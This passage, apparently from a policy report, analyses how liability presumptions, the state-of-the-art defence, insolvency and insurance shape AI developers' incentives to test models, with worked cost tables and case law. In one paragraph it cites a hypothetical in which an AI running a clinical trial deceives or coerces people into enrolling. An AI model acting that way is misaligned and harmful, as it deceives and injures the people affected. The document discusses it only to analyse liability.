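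| What the developer does | Cost if any test removes the presumption | Cost if only the thorough test does |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 7 | 7 |
| Token test | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Quick test | 3.45 | 6.05 |
| Thorough test | 4.9 | 4.9 |

If courts accept any test, the developer runs the token test, which makes the model no safer and returns victims to a 30% chance of winning. If courts accept only the thorough test, the developer runs that one. The rule therefore works only if judges can tell a thorough test from a token one.

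Wagner shares this worry. A judge can compare a list of tests with a checklist, but has more trouble spotting a biased method that the company defends as scientific judgement. She suggests detailed protocols, government certification for complicated studies and criminal penalties for misconduct. She also argues that even if some companies cheated, society would know more about chemicals than it did when most went untested.

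The model bill's focus on independence, time and access addresses the same problem, as does the supervision in Dana's scheme. But supervisors can be weak. Dana notes complaints that the Food and Drug Administration has too little money to oversee companies' research, and that companies press scientists for favourable results. He hopes that regulators could demand more cooperation from a company that wants liability relief than from one that has nothing to gain. If developers choose and pay private certifiers, a strict certifier may also lose clients to a lenient one.

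A presumption against every developer gives developers less reason to run token tests, because no test removes it. They could still benefit from tests that only impress juries.

### Standards that go out of date

A clearer testing standard may become obsolete sooner. Wagner chose the Salmonella assay, which uses bacteria to screen for chemicals that may cause cancer, as the basic test for the interim. It was cheap and produced few false alarms, but it missed more than half of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. No comparably cheap test existed for damage to the nervous system or to reproduction, so a company could have passed the basic test with a product that caused either.

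AI makes this problem worse because models gain abilities that earlier tests did not cover. A list of required evaluations for chatbots that only answer questions would miss the risks of a model that can run software and spend money. If passing those evaluations gave developers immunity, they would have little legal reason to test for anything else. A legislature could ask an expert body to update the list, but the body would need to act quickly, and developers would lobby it to keep the requirements easy.

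An open-ended standard such as "reasonable" testing can keep up with new technology more easily, and so can the German rule, which requires checks that reflect the latest technology. But developers can't be sure what will satisfy a court. Suppose the developer runs the thorough test, but there is only a 50% chance that the court will accept it. Victims' overall chance of winning is then 50%, and testing costs 5.5, still less than the 7 for not testing. But if the records also double the damages, testing costs 7 too, the same as not testing.

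Ramakrishnan offers another moving standard for catastrophic harm. A developer would pay penalties if it skipped a concrete precaution that a comparable developer took and that might have prevented the disaster. One careful company could raise the standard for its rivals, but if no company ran a particular test, none would face penalties for skipping it.

### Victims left without compensation

Exempting developers that test from the presumption can leave the people they injure with nothing. Without a presumption, the developer in the worked example doesn't test, and victims recover $3 million of the $10 million in expected harm. With a presumption only against untested developers, it tests and makes the repair, so the expected harm falls to $3 million, of which victims recover $0.9 million. Their uncompensated losses fall from $7 million to $2.1 million, but anyone still injured is no more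 likely to win a claim than before.

A presumption against every developer does better on this measure if test records don't increase damages. The developer still tests, and uncompensated losses fall to $0.9 million. But if records double the damages, the developer stops testing, expected harm returns to $10 million, and uncompensated losses are $3 million.

Immunity is the hardest rule to defend to someone who has been hurt. In its defense, Wagner argues that more research should mean fewer injuries overall. Dana adds that some victims would never have learned what harmed them without the testing that the relief from liability encouraged. He accepts that this is little comfort to an injured person, who cannot know whether the evidence would have come out anyway.

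Dana therefore prefers to let victims keep their claims and to subsidise liability insurance for companies that test. Every company would have to carry insurance, so victims of small companies could collect too. Insurers might also charge less for tested products, which would give start-ups a reason to test. The drawback is that taxpayers would pay part of the cost of injuries. Dana warns that industries have often captured government insurance programmes, and that the true cost of such subsidies is hard to see in a public budget.

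## The state-of-the-art defence

Even a developer that runs every available test will miss some flaws. The state-of-the-art defence determines who bears the loss when one of them injures somebody. If the defence succeeds, the developer owes nothing, even if the claimant has proved a defect or the court has presumed one. How the defence affects testing depends on what the developer has to show. Lawyers use "state of the art" in at least three senses: what the industry usually does, what was technically feasible, and what anyone could have discovered.

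### Custom, feasibility and discoverability

In *Strict Products Liability, Design Defects and Corporate Decision-Making*, Tietz (1993) uses a Texas case to show the danger of relying on industry custom. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man was thrown from his fishing boat when it hit a submerged object, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine when the driver fell out. Racing boats had carried such devices for over thirty years, but witnesses said that nobody sold one for ordinary boats at the time. The Texas Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this evidence and restored its verdict that the boat was not defective. Tietz objects that such evidence comes close to letting an industry set its own standard of liability.

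A court that tested for technical feasibility would ask whether a safer boat could have been built at a reasonable cost, even if nobody sold one. The boat might well have failed that test, because the seller offered no evidence that the switch would have been expensive or difficult to build.

The discoverability version of the defence concerns knowledge of the danger itself. It would not have helped the boat's seller, because people in boating already knew of the danger. European law uses this version, which is the most relevant to testing because developers discover flaws by testing.

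In the worked example, a presumption gives victims a 70% chance of winning, and testing costs the developer slightly less than not testing. Suppose a valid excuse cuts that chance to 20%, but a developer that has found the flaw cannot use this excuse for the harm that remains after the repair. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| What excuses the developer | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Cheaper option |
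|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 6.1 | Test |
| It did not know of the flaw | 2 | 6.1 | Don't test |
| Its competitors don't test for such flaws | 2 | 6.1 | Don't test |
| Nobody could have made the model safer | 7 | 6.1 | Test |
| Nobody could have discovered the flaw | 7 | 6.1 | Test |

If the defence depends on what the developer itself knew, not testing is by far the cheapest choice. The developer can't rely on the last two defences in this example because a test and a repair both exist, so it still has a reason to test.

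Under a defence based on custom, a developer's best choice depends on what its competitors do. If they all run the quick test described earlier, which costs $500,000 and finds the flaw half the time, a developer that does the same expects to pay about $3.6 million. The thorough test would still cost it $6.1 million. No company gains by testing more than the others, so the whole industry can stay at a low standard.

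A feasibility defence encourages developers to test for flaws they know how to fix. It gives them little reason to look for other flaws or to invent fixes for them.

### What counts as discoverable in Europe

Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's directive excuses a developer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The developer can use this defence even if it has failed to rebut a presumption of defect under Article 10.

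The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, and the leading interpretation is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British law excused a producer if makers of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape by taking its industry's usual precautions. The court dismissed the case, since the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the law in that way. But it explained what a producer has to prove:

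- Industry practice is not the test. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field.
- The producer's own knowledge doesn't matter either, because the law presumes that it was informed.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European company could not be expected to find. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, points out that machine translation and AI now make it harder to claim ignorance of such work.

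A published method of getting a model to give dangerous medical advice would clearly be accessible to an AI developer, but a competitor's confidential test results probably would not be. The defence therefore gives developers a reason to follow safety research and run the tests it describes. It gives them much less reason to invent new tests, and may discourage them from publishing any they invent, because publication makes more flaws discoverable for all developers, including themselves.

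An English case shows how narrow the defence can be. The High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. The blood services knew that some donations were infected but at first had no test to identify them. Mr Justice Burton held them liable anyway. According to Mondaq's *hepatitis c judgment*, he ruled that a producer that knows, or ought to know, of a possible defect supplies the product at its own risk. He also considered the tests the producer could have used irrelevant to whether the blood was defective. The government chose not to appeal, partly to spare the claimants more uncertainty, according to Hansard (2001).

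Other courts have disagreed about this kind of risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence in the exploding-bottle case because bottlers knew that some reused bottles had hidden cracks. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted it for blood that carried HIV at a stage when no test could detect the virus. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that English judges have since become more willing to weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

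Under Burton's approach, a company can be liable for a known risk that no test would have removed. Evidence of diligence does not excuse the company, so it gains from testing only if the tests prevent injuries.

### Products that stay under the developer's control

Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether anyone could have discovered the defect when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Article 11 of the 2024 directive also covers the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which under Article 4(5) lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore keeps control until it retires the model.

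Suppose the developer launches a chatbot in January, and in June researchers publish a test showing that it dismisses chest pain late in long conversations. If a patient follows the chatbot's advice to dismiss chest pain in September, the defence will probably fail, because the developer could have discovered and corrected the flaw by then.

The defence is harder to apply to a patient injured in March. Article 11 refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so the developer could argue that it need only show that the flaw was undiscoverable in January. Recital 59 also gives both options, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the flaw must have been undiscoverable throughout it. Taken literally, that would make the developer liable for the March injury even though nobody could have discovered the flaw until June. A compromise would be to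 ask whether anyone could have discovered the flaw by the time of the injury. Courts have not yet decided between these readings.

On every reading except the first, the developer has a reason to test again after launch as methods improve. The rule could also encourage a developer to publish a model's weights and give up control, since it could then argue that later discoveries don't count. That argument may fail if the developer can still supply updated versions, even if many users never install them.

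Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after launch, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control. A developer that introduces a flaw through an update would have to show that nobody could have discovered it.

### The option to remove the defence

European governments have disagreed about this defence since the 1970s. Izquierdo Grau traces the debate to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused severe malformations in about 4,000 babies there. The European Commission's first proposal, in 1976, would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The 1985 directive included the defence but let member states remove it. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for blood products. Germany has had a separate liability law for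 medicines since 1976.

In 2022, the Commission proposed ending these exceptions, but the governments insisted on keeping them. Under Article 18 of the new directive, a state can keep an existing exception if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also create a new one for specific types of product if this is proportionate and serves a public interest, such as public health. It must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion, which is not binding.

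A state could therefore remove the defence for medical chatbots, for example, but probably not for all software. Izquierdo Grau warns that such exceptions could make AI developers' liability differ between countries. A developer that sells one model across the EU might then test to the strictest country's standard, or withdraw the model from that country.

### American courts and statutes

The Supreme Court of New Jersey briefly restricted the state-of-the-art defence more than most European countries have. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), people harmed by asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s they had believed only workers in asbestos textile mills were in danger. The court refused to consider whether anyone could have known about the wider risk. It reasoned partly that if companies pay for hazards they fail to discover,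 they will invest more in safety research.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It held that a manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information available when it distributed the drug. But the manufacturer had to prove what information was available. This is a useful compromise for testing, since a company that has not studied its product can't win simply because the victim has no studies either.

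Tietz doubts that the asbestos danger was unknowable. In his view, the companies had enough general information to justify more tests, which would almost certainly have revealed the specific risk. On this reading, the court in *Beshada* punished them for failing to investigate a warning sign.

The 1998 Restatement sided with *Feldman*. It judges designs and warnings by the risks foreseeable at the time of sale, including those that reasonable testing would have revealed. It notes that "state of the art" has several meanings, and treats industry practice as relevant but not decisive.

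Some state legislatures have gone further in protecting manufacturers. Indiana presumes, unless the victim proves otherwise, that a product was not defective and its maker was not negligent if the product conformed to the generally recognised state of the art when it was designed and produced. Kentucky has a similar presumption for products whose design, manufacture and testing conformed either to prevailing standards or to the state of the art. Colorado's presumption distinguishes the state of the art from industry standards, so following custom isn't enough.

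These presumptions work in the opposite direction from those in Article 10 of the EU directive. They could still encourage testing if judges required developers to show that they had used the best available methods. But if judges accept whatever is "generally recognised", the rule becomes a defence based on custom. That is a particular risk for AI, where a few companies largely determine what is normal practice.

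### Would liability for undiscoverable flaws improve testing?

In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), the American legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar considered whether courts should judge a product by what people knew when the company sold it or by what they have learned since. Under the second standard, hindsight liability, a company is liable for dangers discovered after the sale, so it cannot rely on the state-of-the-art defence.

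Supporters of the defence argue that a company can't test for something that nobody knows how to find. Suppose that no research could reveal the flaw in the worked example. If the developer still released the model, removing the defence would raise its expected damages from $2 million to $7 million without preventing any injuries. A developer that expected to earn $5 million from the model would not release it. Society would lose if the model was worth more than the $10 million in expected harm, but gain if it was worth less.

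Critics reply that companies can often expand what is knowable. Suppose no existing test finds the flaw, but $500,000 of research would produce a test that does. Running that test would then cost the usual $2 million.

| | Cost without research | Cost with research and testing |
|---|---|---|
| With the defence | 2 | 6.6 |
| Without the defence | 7 | 6.6 |

The developer would do the research only if it couldn't use the defence. Even then, it would spend no more than $900,000 on it, although a test that finds this flaw is worth up to $3 million more than it costs to run. The developer might spend more if it could use the same test on later models, or less if it could wait for a competitor to develop one.

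Tietz favours holding companies responsible for unknown design risks because it gives companies a reason to look for those risks. He reports that two prominent opponents, the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, conceded that such liability might lead companies to invest more in safety. They rejected the liability anyway, because unforeseeable risks are hard to insure and because a manufacturer should face a standard that it is "capable of meeting". Henderson and Twerski went on to draft the 1998 Restatement.

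In 2004 the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, studied the economic effects of the defence for the European Commission. It concluded that the defence helped balance innovation against consumer protection. It argued that without the defence, companies would divert money from research to insurance, and those in high-risk industries would struggle to find affordable cover. It also argued that the defence encourages companies to keep up with the latest knowledge, since they can't use the defence otherwise.

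That last argument supports testing with known methods, but not inventing new ones. The study is also weak evidence about testing in general, because it did not measure how much companies tested with and without the defence. Comparing countries would not settle the matter either. Finland and Luxembourg have removed the defence, but they are small markets, and a company that sells the same product throughout Europe has little reason to test more because of them.

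### Behaviour that emerges after release

AI developers know that their models sometimes behave in ways that nobody predicted. Izquierdo Grau argues that this unpredictability is a known, inherent risk of AI, so developers should not be allowed to rely on it as a defence. The EU directive's recital on unexpected behaviour gives this argument some support, but it explains when a product is defective, not when the defence applies, and recitals are not binding on their own.

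Whether the state-of-the-art defence succeeds may depend on how precisely a court describes the defect. If the defect is that the model is unpredictable, every developer knows about it, and the defence has almost no role in AI cases. The defence could matter more if the court describes the defect as dismissing chest pain after three hours of conversation about religion, since perhaps nobody knew the model would do that.

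The hepatitis case only partly supports the broader description. The blood services knew what the danger was but could not tell which bags were infected. A developer is in the same position if it knows that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations but can't predict which ones. It would be liable under Burton's approach.

A new kind of failure is more like the one in *Heritage v. Pioneer Brokerage* (1979), an Alaska case that Tietz criticises. The manufacturer knew that its mobile home gave off formaldehyde and that formaldehyde was hazardous, but an expert testified that science had not linked such low concentrations to the permanent lung damage one resident suffered. The court held that the jury should consider whether the danger was scientifically knowable. Tietz objects that the ruling gave manufacturers no reason to learn more about the toxicity of their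 materials or to replace them. An AI developer that notices strange behaviour in testing but doesn't investigate could argue, like the manufacturer, that the danger wasn't scientifically knowable.

Nguyen takes a middle position. He notes that Australia's Federal Court called the defence "very narrow" in a case about surgical mesh, and expects courts to reject it for AI flaws that reasonable testing would have revealed. But he thinks the defence will be hard to apply to hidden flaws in systems that keep changing, and that manufacturers could exploit the uncertainty. He would keep the defence but have regulators in fields such as healthcare and transport set binding safety benchmarks.

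Courts could ask whether a failure that appeared after release could have been found earlier. If an evaluator can reproduce it on a saved copy of the original model with methods available at launch, the flaw was discoverable, even if nobody looked for it. The defence is more convincing if finding the failure required millions of users or a tool that did not yet exist. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers may lose even that defence once complaints reveal the problem.

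Keeping a narrow defence could encourage more testing than abolishing it. Suppose the model in the worked example also has a 10% chance of a second flaw that no available test can find and that would cause another $100 million of harm. Only a developer with thorough test records can prove that no available test would have found the flaw, which cuts the victims' chance of winning over it to 20%.

| | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
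|---|---|---|
| Narrow defence | 14 | 8.1 |
| No defence | 14 | 13.1 |

With the defence, testing saves the developer $5.9 million instead of $0.9 million. Testing would still be worthwhile if test records doubled the damages for the harm that remains after the first flaw is repaired, because it would then cost $10.2 million. The advantage of testing shrinks if a developer that skipped it can wait until someone sues, run the tests that were available at release on a saved copy of the system, and show that they would have found nothing. Courts could prevent this by reserving the defence for developers that ran the available tests before release, but Article 11 contains no such condition.

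## Insolvency and insurance

In the worked example so far, the developer can pay whatever a court awards. A developer that can't pay has no financial reason to care about damages beyond its means, because it goes bankrupt however large they are. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm and treats the accident as a $30,000 loss.

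Suppose a presumption gives victims a 70% chance of winning, but the developer in the worked example has only $50 million to pay them. Not testing then costs it an expected $3.5 million instead of $7 million. Testing still costs an expected $6.1 million, because the developer can pay in full for the $30 million of harm that remains after the repair. It therefore doesn't test, and wouldn't even if victims were certain to win. The presumption leads to testing only if the developer has more than about $87 million.

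### A disaster larger than the company

Ramakrishnan gives an example with much higher stakes. A developer with assets of $5 billion has a model that, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety regimes, which could include testing as well as safeguards. The table shows the expected totals, in millions of dollars, under strict liability if victims always win.

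| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of disaster | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but the developer picks the basic one. Moving from basic to advanced would cost it $40 million and save it only $25 million, or 0.5% of the $5 billion it could lose.

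A presumption makes no difference here. The basic regime is the developer's cheapest option whenever victims have more than a 20% chance of winning, so raising that chance from 30% to 70%, or to certainty, doesn't change its choice. It would choose differently only if it had more to lose:

| Victims' chance of winning | Assets above which it chooses the advanced regime | Assets above which it chooses the comprehensive regime |
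|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $26.7 billion | $125 billion |
| 0.7 | $11.4 billion | $53.6 billion |
| 1 | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |

A presumption therefore most affects companies of middling wealth. A developer with $60 billion would move from the advanced to the comprehensive regime if victims' chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would choose the comprehensive regime at either probability.

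### Whether negligence works better

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer facing bankruptcy more reason to take care than strict liability does. Precautions make a disaster less likely under either rule, but under negligence they can also save the company after a disaster, if they lead the jury to find that it acted reasonably.

Suppose a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, while the basic regime still costs $60 million in total. The developer now chooses the advanced regime, as Ramakrishnan predicts.

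He thinks some of this incentive would survive if the developer had to prove its care. In the example, the advanced regime remains cheaper if a developer using it has more than a 60% chance of convincing the jury that it was careful, and would certainly lose if it used the basic regime. Reversing the burden of proof could even help. If victims had to prove carelessness and had only a 70% chance of doing so against a developer using the basic regime, that regime would cost $45 million, less than the advanced regime costs on its own. A presumption of carelessness can therefore influence a company that a presumption of defect would not.

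The advantage has limits. Ramakrishnan's own figures don't support his claim that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. That regime costs $200 million, and the developer can always choose the basic one for an expected $60 million or less. If the court accepted nothing short of the comprehensive regime, the developer would go back to the basic one, so a stricter standard would lead to less care. Only a developer with more than $30 billion would adopt the comprehensive regime under that standard, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

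Economists also disagree about whether insolvency is generally less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell, like Ramakrishnan, concluded that it is, but assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. One likely reason is that victims can't collect the money a company has spent on testing if it goes bankrupt, so the company doesn't bear the full cost of that testing. This effect barely changes Ramakrishnan's totals when the risk of disaster is 1% or less. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) also dispute the general claim in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*.

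### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the largest disasters, but still prefers strict liability to negligence. He argues that negligence requires only well-established precautions, whereas a developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply.

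In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that negligence law can't cover harm from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because there is no precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

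Weil proposes addressing disasters that would bankrupt the developer by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

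This could change the choice of Ramakrishnan's developer. Suppose that under each regime such a near miss is ten times as likely as the disaster, and that the award equals the expected cost of the remaining risk. The developer's total expected cost is then about $260 million under the basic regime, $125 million under the advanced one and $207 million under the comprehensive one, so it chooses the advanced regime. The awards are still too small to make it bear the whole risk, because it pays them only if a near miss happens. Under the basic regime, the chance of a near miss is 10%, so the award would have to be $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The developer can't pay that, but the prospect of losing all $5 billion in a near miss would make the comprehensive regime its cheapest option.

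Unlike ordinary punitive damages, the ones Weil proposes would depend on the size of the risk, not on what the developer knew, so a developer couldn't avoid them by not testing. Test records might still help victims prove how large the risk was.

Weil acknowledges that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than compensation. In his example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, although he points out that regulators face the same problem before anything has gone wrong. He suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislators could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

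The proposal also fails if disasters come without warning. Even with warnings, a developer might learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and says awards should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Otherwise, a developer could spend its testing budget on the failures most likely to bring a lawsuit.

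### Whether the largest developers could pay

Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer is much smaller than today's leading companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and finished the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company that could pay out that much would bear the whole $200 billion in the example, and would choose the comprehensive regime if victims had more than about a 19% chance of winning.

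But a company can't pay victims with its market value. That value reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster might destroy much of it before any court ruled. Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion to $1.75 trillion within hours of its shares opening, a drop larger than the harm in Ramakrishnan's example. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If that were all a developer could pay, a presumption that raised victims' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 would move the developer from the advanced to the comprehensive regime.

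The rest of the market value still matters, because shareholders could lose all of it in a bankruptcy. To the extent that a disaster would destroy that value even without liability, by driving away customers or leading governments to shut the company down, the developer already has a reason to test.

The damage from some possible disasters would exceed even these sums. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. One would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, would cause $5 trillion. A developer worth less than $1 trillion loses everything in both cases, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release or to run tests that would show which one is safer. Start-ups and companies that retrain downloaded models face the same problem at much lower levels of damage. A rich company can also limit its liability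 by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts make the parent company pay.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, but warns that a single failure could cause losses larger than any insurer can absorb. Such liability would give developers the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst catastrophes.

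### Making developers insure

Insurance could restore the missing incentive, but a developer that can't pay full damages has little reason to buy it. Under the basic regime, full cover for Ramakrishnan's developer would cost $2 billion at a fair price, while without insurance the developer expects to lose only $50 million. The other $1.95 billion of the premium would protect victims rather than the company.

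Shavell therefore considers compulsory insurance. If insurers can observe how careful a company is and price its policy accordingly, the company pays for the full risk it creates. Ramakrishnan's developer would then face society's totals from the first table and choose the comprehensive regime. Full cover isn't necessary. If victims always win, the developer would choose the advanced regime with compulsory cover of more than $3 billion, on top of its own $5 billion, and the comprehensive regime with cover of more than $32.5 billion.

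If insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance weakens a developer's incentive to take it. The premium is the same whatever the developer does, and the insurer pays for any disaster, so a fully insured developer has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Shavell expects insurers to check for a safety device more easily than they can judge how well a company trains its staff. Similarly, an AI insurer could more easily confirm that a filter exists than judge whether the red-teamers had enough time and skill.

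Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers could not deploy a system until they had persuaded an insurer that it was safe or raised enough money to insure themselves. This would give them a reason to test before release instead of waiting for a lawsuit. Weil rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

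Compulsory insurance would also keep some developers out of the market. That may be desirable if their models are dangerous, but insurers with little experience of AI might also refuse to cover a careful start-up. A rule requiring developers to hold minimum assets would be cruder still. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such a rule may undesirably exclude companies simply because they are poor.

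### When insurance discourages testing

Insurance can discourage companies from testing, even those that can pay for all the harm they might cause. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous or fairly safe. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that expected damages are $18 million if the product is dangerous and $2 million if it is fairly safe. Without testing, the company can insure against both possibilities for a fixed $10 million.

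Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the product is dangerous, and that precautions would cut the total cost of a dangerous product to $14 million. The company would then pay $14 million if the product is dangerous or $2 million if it is safe, an average of $8 million. Testing saves $2 million on average, but it replaces a fixed cost with an uncertain one, so a company that is risk-averse enough will prefer not to test.

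This problem is separate from the fear of creating evidence, since it would exist even if no jury saw the test results. It probably matters more for small companies than for large ones, whose shareholders can spread risk across many investments. In earlier work, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that the problem disappears if insurers can't tell whether a company has tested. An insurer could also solve it by refusing to cover untested products, or by fixing the premium before the test and rewarding the company for any precautions it then takes.

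Insurers can also encourage testing in other ways. They could require a particular evaluation before release, hire their own red-teamers, or insist on new tests after a major update. Most liability policies last a year, so an insurer could also raise the price after a bad incident. But a developer might worry that victims' lawyers would obtain the test results it gave its insurer.

### What insurers are doing

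Many insurers are instead trying to avoid AI risks. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, an organisation that drafts policy wording for American insurers:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
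- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, probably in preparation for adopting them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Other policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

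As Jergler describes them, the ISO exclusions depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, not on how well anyone tested it. A developer whose policy contained CG 40 47 would have no general liability cover for an injury like the Florida pastor's, even if it had thoroughly tested the AI's medical advice.

Losing cover could still encourage some developers to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that without insurance, liability gives companies that dislike risk a reason to learn about their products. Businesses that use AI may also lose cover and start asking developers for test results or a promise to pay for any harm. If a developer can't pay, though, an exclusion mainly reduces what victims can collect.

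Some start-ups are selling specialist cover. Harbor, a San Francisco company that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The monitoring addresses Shavell's worry about insurers that can't observe care, but it checks how customers use AI after release. The cover encourages testing by the model's developer only if Harbor charges more to insure agents built on poorly tested models.

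The insurance market may also affect the liability rules. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the availability of insurance will help determine how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose. If insurers refuse to cover a risk, developers can argue that a presumption would expose them to losses they can't insure. Lawmakers could accept that argument and weaken the presumption, or treat the insurers' refusal as a reason to require more testing before release.

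## Evidence from manufacturing and medical devices

Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to liability comes from American manufacturers, especially makers of medical devices. These companies face many lawsuits, and economists can measure their research budgets, patents and applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. These measures are only indirect signs of testing.

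### When the threat of liability rises or falls

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure each company's exposure. Over most of the range, companies with higher liability costs did more research, the opposite of what we would expect if liability mainly scared companies away from new products. At the sample average, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but at very high costs the effect turned negative.

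The link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore connect this to the growing importance of lawsuits over defective designs, which give a company a reason to study its designs more closely. But they compared different companies and did not study the effects of a change in the law. A company that does a lot of research may pay more for insurance because its products are newer and riskier, so the 15% could overstate the effect of liability.

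*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) uses data from 1985 to 2005 to compare states before and after they limited the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo report that patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where states capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. The caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general slump in those states is an unlikely explanation.

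The proposed explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely. When a cap on damages reduces that fear, demand for those devices falls, and inventing them becomes less rewarding. Differences across specialties support this explanation, since the effect was large in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry and optics. The caps seem to have had no effect on the number of patents of the highest or lowest quality.

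The AI equivalent would be a hospital that is liable when a chatbot misleads its patients. The hospital would have a reason to pay more for a well-tested model, which would give the developer a reason to test even if nobody could sue it directly. A presumption that moved liability from the hospital to the developer would increase the developer's exposure but weaken the hospital's demand for well-tested models.

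### Suppliers that withdrew from a market

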